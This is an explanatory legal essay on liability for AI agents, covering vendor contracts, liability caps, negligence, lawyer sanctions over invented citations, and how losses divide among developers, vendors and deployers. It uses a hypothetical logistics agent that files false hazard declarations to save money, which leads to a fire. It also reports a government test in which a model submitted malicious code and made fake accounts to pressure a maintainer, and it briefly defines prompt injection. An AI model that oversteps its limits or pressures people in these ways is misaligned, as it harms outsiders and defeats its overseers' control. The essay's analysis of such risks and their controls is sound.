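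Leong does not say who would be liable, and the following legal analysis and some of its facts are not hers. Suppose the manufacturer sells cordless drills. The system switches to a cheaper battery supplier, then packs the batteries in the same cartons as the drills to save space. It then finds that cartons described as "hand tools" clear customs faster, and uses that description for everything. Each change saves money, but the lithium batteries now ship without the required hazard declaration. A carton catches fire and injures a dock worker.

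The developer of the underlying model could not have foreseen a fire in a carton of drills, but it could more easily have foreseen that an agent with a goal and tools would sometimes break rules at other people's expense. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that during its July test Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, though no harm resulted. A developer would now struggle to argue that an agent acting against outsiders was unforeseeable, although this test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off.

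The developer would be liable only if it could have controlled the risk as well as foreseen it. A developer that sells the same general model to thousands of businesses does not choose this system's goal or permissions. Under the rule applied to Google, the worker would have to show that the model itself was defective or that the developer had substantially helped to build it into the logistics system.

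The worker's best claim is probably against the vendor. The vendor set the system to keep optimising and connected it to the customs forms, so it could expect false declarations in particular. It could also easily have made the design safer by requiring approval before the system changed a description. If the vendor sold the same software to many manufacturers, Sharkey's approach would treat the software as a product. If the vendor built the system for this manufacturer alone, the worker might have only a negligence claim.

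The manufacturer, as deployer, knew that its drills contained lithium batteries and that the shipments needed a declaration. A jury would ask what limits the manufacturer set, whether anyone checked the forms, and how it reacted to warnings such as a query from a customs officer the week before. The manufacturer could not easily deny responsibility for the declarations. Baker McKenzie notes that agency law makes a business responsible for what its agents do within their authority, and suggests that similar reasoning will apply to AI agents. The worker could sue all three companies. The manufacturer's customers, whose drills merely arrived late, would usually have to rely on their contracts, because tort law rarely compensates purely financial loss.

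### Agents that act before anyone reviews them

In April 2025 Leong wrote that truly agentic systems were "not really here yet, despite the hype". In her August 2026 article on lawyers' use of AI, she described them as something lawyers must govern. A lawyer may catch a chatbot's bad answer before using it, but an agent "can act on that bad answer before anyone reviews it", for example by filing a document with a court or deleting a record.

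The two statements are sixteen months apart, and the technology changed in between. The dates could matter in court because a jury judges a company by what it could have known when it acted. A company whose AI agent caused an accident in early 2025 could have cited Leong's first article as evidence that even specialists regarded such systems as a future problem, but it could not make that argument about an accident today.

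Leong also names controls that she says barely existed five years ago. She recommends them for legal work, but they would apply equally well to the drills.

| Leong's control | Possible effect in the battery example |
|---|---|
| Least-privilege access, which limits an agent to what its task needs | The system could read customs descriptions but not change them |
| Restricted external actions | It could order only from approved battery suppliers |
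| Human approval before anything is filed or sent | A customs clerk would see the new description |
| Logging | Staff could trace the description back to the earlier changes |
| A reliable kill switch | Staff could stop the remaining shipments after the first query |

She adds that lawyers need to understand defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. Unlike testing, most of the controls work even if nobody predicted the particular failure. But a clerk who approves 400 declarations a day may stop reading them, and a kill switch is useless until someone notices a problem.

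### Whether testing protects a company or proves that it knew

A red team's report, like an audit, can help either side in a lawsuit. It helps the defendant more in a negligence case than in a disparate impact case, because records of thorough tests and repairs are good evidence of reasonable care. A company also gains little by avoiding tests, since negligence law generally requires it to guard against dangers it should have known about.

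Test records can also give the plaintiff an estimate of how likely the harm was. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose human approval of customs forms would cost the vendor $200,000 a year, and its own tests indicate a one percent chance each year of a $50 million fire. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so a jury could find the omission careless. Without the tests, the worker would need an expert to estimate the chance of a fire, and the vendor's lawyers would dispute the estimate.

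Test records are most dangerous to a company where the law requires actual knowledge. In *Garcia*, for example, Google's internal reports supported the claim that it had aided wrongdoing. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes how internal design debates, test data and early drafts of safety warnings emerge before trial, and how the plaintiff's lawyers then tell the jury that the company "chose speed to market over safety". Privilege may keep some of this material from the plaintiff, as it did in *Mobley*.

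Even a good test before release covers only what the company could have learned by then. Sharkey argues that developers cannot test a model, document their efforts and then ignore risks that emerge in use, because manufacturers can have a duty to warn after a sale. Leong's concern about drift leads to the same practical conclusion, since some failures appear only after months of operation. But she wrote in 2025 that the long tests she wanted did not yet exist, so a company that skipped them then had a reasonable excuse. In contrast, a company that now lets an agent file documents without human approval is omitting a precaution that its own lawyers may already use.

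## Contracts and the responsibility that a deployer keeps

The dock worker in the battery example never signed a contract with the manufacturer, the vendor or the developer. Even if the manufacturer had agreed to accept every risk of the vendor's software, the worker could still sue the vendor. The agreement would matter afterwards, when the companies argued over who should pay the award. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in a remark quoted by Stanford Law School that the deployer is usually the one liable but can sometimes recover money from the model's developer, depending largely on whether and how the deployer fine-tuned the model.

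A contract mainly settles how the companies share the cost. It can limit an injured person's rights only if that person accepted it, as people often do when they sign up for an app. Even then, a court may refuse to enforce it.

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses from specified claims, often including legal fees. A liability cap sets the most that one company can owe the other. An audit right lets a customer inspect the vendor's system or records, which helps the customer find faults early and prove who caused an accident.

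According to the earlier article on third-party liability from Leong's IAPP page, a vendor's duty to outsiders "may override risk-management clauses in the contract". For example, after a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a federal judge found that Marriott's technology contractor, Accenture, owed Marriott's customers its own duty of care. *Mobley* has since exposed a vendor to discrimination claims from people who were never its customers, and the AI LEAD Act would restrict developers' use of contractual waivers.

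### Leong's advice to law firms

Leong's fullest treatment of contracts is her August 2026 article, which advises law firms as deployers. She tells them to negotiate a ban on training models with the firm's inputs unless the firm expressly approves, and clear commitments on retention and deletion, security, and audit rights. She also wants liability terms "matched to the realistic scope of harm". She gives no figure, but the phrase implies that the software's price is a poor basis for a liability cap. A research tool that costs a few thousand dollars a year can contribute to the loss of a case worth millions.

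She adds that a firm "cannot outsource that responsibility to a vendor". She doesn't specify which responsibility she means, but earlier in the article she says a lawyer cannot outsource independent judgment, ethical duties or final responsibility for legal work. These are duties to clients and courts, so her rule doesn't prevent a firm from making the vendor pay for a mistake.

Contracts also protect a firm only when its staff use the tools it bought. Leong warns that if a firm offers no approved tools, lawyers will turn to consumer products outside its control, a practice known as shadow AI. A negotiated ban on training AI with the firm's data does not protect a client's merger plans if an associate pastes them into a personal account.

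Leong appears to have published little else on buying AI. In the video *AI in legal practice*, Fennessy and Leong discussed lawyers' duties on consent, confidentiality, supervision and verification. The earlier IAPP article advises vendors to document each client's exact specifications and to include disclaimers and specific assignments of liability, partly because a vendor may have a defence if the client's specifications caused the defect. A law firm that follows Leong's 2026 advice may therefore face a vendor with a detailed record of what the firm requested.

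### Professional duties and court sanctions

Leong bases the lawyer's responsibility on the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand what a tool can and cannot do before they use it. The duty of confidentiality requires them to protect client information, including from a vendor that might train on it. The supervision rules require partners and managers to oversee AI tools as well as people. The duty of candour makes lawyers responsible for what they file in court.

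Her first example of a failure is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers in New York relied on precedents that ChatGPT had invented. She contrasts that period of warnings with stricter enforcement in 2026, citing *LNU v. Blanche*. In that immigration case, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

Their opening brief cited two cases that did not exist. Law graduates without licences had written the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited. The firm said that it prohibited AI and that the lawyers hadn't known anyone was using it. The Ninth Circuit did not accept this excuse, because a lawyer who signs a brief attests to its accuracy however it was prepared. Under its reasoning, lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false brief, and using AI to draft it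 is not itself a violation.

The lawyers blamed typing errors, and one of them told the judges three times that AI "was not used" before conceding that it was possible. The Ninth Circuit said it imposed such severe discipline because of this repeated lack of candour, and that prompt disclosure might have led to lesser sanctions. Leong also mentions the lack of candour, so the case shouldn't be read as setting six months as the usual penalty for a false citation.

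Other judges have punished reliance on AI and poor supervision. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a fee dispute in June 2026 because both sides had filed invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a California lawyer was fined mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed such citations.

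These cases show why a contract cannot remove professional responsibility. A vendor could reimburse a $2,500 fine, but a suspended lawyer would still be unable to practice.

### How a cap divides a $2 million loss

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from Leong. A deployer owes an injured customer $2 million after its AI software fails. It pays the vendor $100,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The deployer can recover at most $100,000 from the vendor, so it bears at least $1.9 million of the loss.

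| Contract and circumstances | Vendor pays | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor broke no promise in the contract | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Cap of one year's fees | $100,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Cap of five years' fees | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Indemnity that covers the claim, with no cap | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| The same indemnity, but the vendor has only $300,000 | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |

A cap sets only the maximum the deployer can recover. To recover anything, the deployer must show that the vendor broke a promise or is otherwise liable to it, which is difficult if the vendor sold the software "as is". An indemnity avoids much of that argument, but only for the claims it lists, and an indemnity subject to the cap would still leave the deployer with $1.9 million.

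A customer that can't get an unlimited indemnity may still get a higher cap. National Law Review advises customers to seek caps set at a multiple of the fees. It expects some vendors to refuse indemnities for biased or inaccurate outputs, and suggests that customers use any refusal as leverage to negotiate for bias detection or human review. PLUS (2026), an association for professional liability insurers, asks whether courts will enforce indemnities for discrimination claims.

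A contract clause does not protect the deployer if the vendor cannot pay. A start-up may promise unlimited indemnity and go bankrupt after its first serious accident. For agents that pose high risks, *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers may have to carry insurance or post a bond before they receive certification. A deployer could already ask for proof of insurance in its contract, but it would also need to check that the policy covers harm caused by AI.

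### What vendors offer for AI agents

Standard terms in 2026 place most of the risk of using an agent on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising the agents in proportion to the possible consequences. The indemnity for outputs covers only intellectual property claims, so it would not help the dock worker's employer or a shopper whom an agent had misled.

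Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap either party's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Anthropic's indemnity is exempt from the cap, but it too covers only intellectual property. In the $2 million example, a deployer that bought directly from Anthropic on these terms would be in the second row of the table at best.

Some terms can shift more of the costs to the customer. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets OpenAI require a business customer to indemnify it against claims related to the customer's own applications, and the cap doesn't limit this indemnity. Suppose the logistics vendor had built its system on an OpenAI model under this agreement. If the dock worker sued OpenAI and won, OpenAI could ask the vendor for the whole award. The vendor might resist, since courts often require clear wording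 before they let a company recover the cost of its own negligence.

The same agreement shows how hard Leong's audit rights may be to get. OpenAI offers customers a copy of its latest independent security audit reports at most once a year. Those reports concern security controls, so a law firm couldn't learn from them how often the model invents cases. A vendor that builds on the model also can't promise its own customers an inspection it has no right to make.

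In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) found a similar pattern in 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers consistently made users responsible for correctness and legal compliance, although their indemnities and caps varied. He argues that the terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent. This makes sense when a programmer reviews each suggestion, but less so when an agent makes a long series of changes alone.

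Liability caps are also common in ordinary software contracts. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack used data from the contract certification company TermScout to compare AI contracts with ordinary online software contracts. 88 percent of AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81 percent of software vendors generally. The contracts differed more in what vendors promised. Only 17 percent of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42 percent of the others, and 17 percent committed the vendor to follow all applicable laws, compared with 36 percent. With fewer promises to enforce, a customer may recover less than the cap allows.

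The law on agents' dealings with outsiders is less clear than these contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes the registration statement for Anthropic's public offering, in which the company called it "unclear" when an agent's actions would legally bind its user or the business deploying it. If the logistics agent ordered 10,000 unwanted batteries, these contracts would make the manufacturer, rather than the developer, responsible for the order, but they would not settle whether the battery supplier could insist on payment.

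### Whether the rule applies beyond lawyers

A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it personally, which is unusual. Most companies are allowed to delegate work, and negligence law doesn't automatically make them liable for a contractor's mistakes. If a hidden flaw in the insulin pump caused the overdose, the hospital could argue that it had chosen an approved device, trained its nurses and had no way to find the flaw, whereas the lawyer who signed the brief in *Lnu* had no equivalent defence.

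*Managing AI Risk* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, tells boards that businesses are accountable for the outputs of third-party AI tools. This is prudent advice for directors but too broad as a statement of law. It fits discrimination law well, because an employer that uses a vendor's tool to reject applicants has still rejected them, and Title VII applies whatever the vendor promised. In a negligence case, however, the deployer is responsible for its own choices about which tool to buy, what to let it do and how to supervise the results.

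A narrower version of Leong's rule applies to deployers generally. Deployers cannot use a vendor contract to cancel a duty they owe to someone else, though they can arrange for the vendor to reimburse them. Even lawyers don't guarantee perfect results from the work they supervise, since the supervision rules generally require reasonable efforts. Professional discipline is also separate from compensation, so a client harmed by a false citation would still have to prove malpractice to recover damages.

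### Whether deployers should bear most of the loss

A five-person clinic that buys an AI agent to handle its appointments has little say over the contract. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) offers lawyers sample clauses that favour the buyer, but advises buyers who can't negotiate to consider how much risk they will tolerate. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) likewise notes that better terms may not be available for off-the-shelf tools. It argues that contracts are contradictory when they leave the supplier largely in control of an agent's behaviour but make the customer responsible for keeping that behaviour legal.

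The clinic also knows little about the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that users best understand how they will use a system but may not know about failures identified further up the supply chain. The vendor may not know much more. Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026) reports that buyers too often meet vendors who cannot answer basic questions about their own products. Vendors may also disclaim errors from underlying models they do not control, according to Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech Sourcing* (2026).

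Vendors have a reasonable answer to part of this. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) describes their argument that a customer's own data and its use of the results can cause the loss. A vendor that accepted unlimited liability for every customer would also have to charge more, even to customers who use the software carefully.

The main reply is that the deployer chooses how to use and supervise the system. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that organisations decide whether to deploy a system and how much authority to give it, and concludes that "The deployer owns the deployment". A clinic, for example, can let the agent propose appointments but not cancel them. The injured person has made none of these choices. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that when jurors blame the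 AI itself, a person or company must absorb that share, and if it falls on the victim, the victim receives less compensation.

This is a good reason to let the patient sue a clinic that was careless, but a weaker reason to leave the clinic with the final bill. The clinic's choice of vendor means little if competing vendors offer similar terms. The clinic could decline to use AI, but Leong writes that lawyers "may not realistically be able" to carry out their duties without these tools. If that is true, lawyers' decision to use AI is weak evidence that they freely accepted the risk.

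A fairer division would allocate liability by each party's ability to prevent harm beforehand and its resources to remedy it afterwards, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes. *Delegation Rights* proposes a separate scheme, which would make the provider responsible when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. Under that scheme, the clinic would pay if it knowingly overrode a required warning before letting the agent cancel appointments, while the provider would pay if the agent cancelled them without permission.

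To use such a rule, the clinic would need records of the permissions it set and the actions the agent took. Clifford Chance warns that customers without explicit contractual rights may be unable to obtain logs or the supplier's help with an investigation. A small deployer might gain more from a right to those records than from a slightly higher cap, because without the records it may be unable to prove that the vendor owes it anything.
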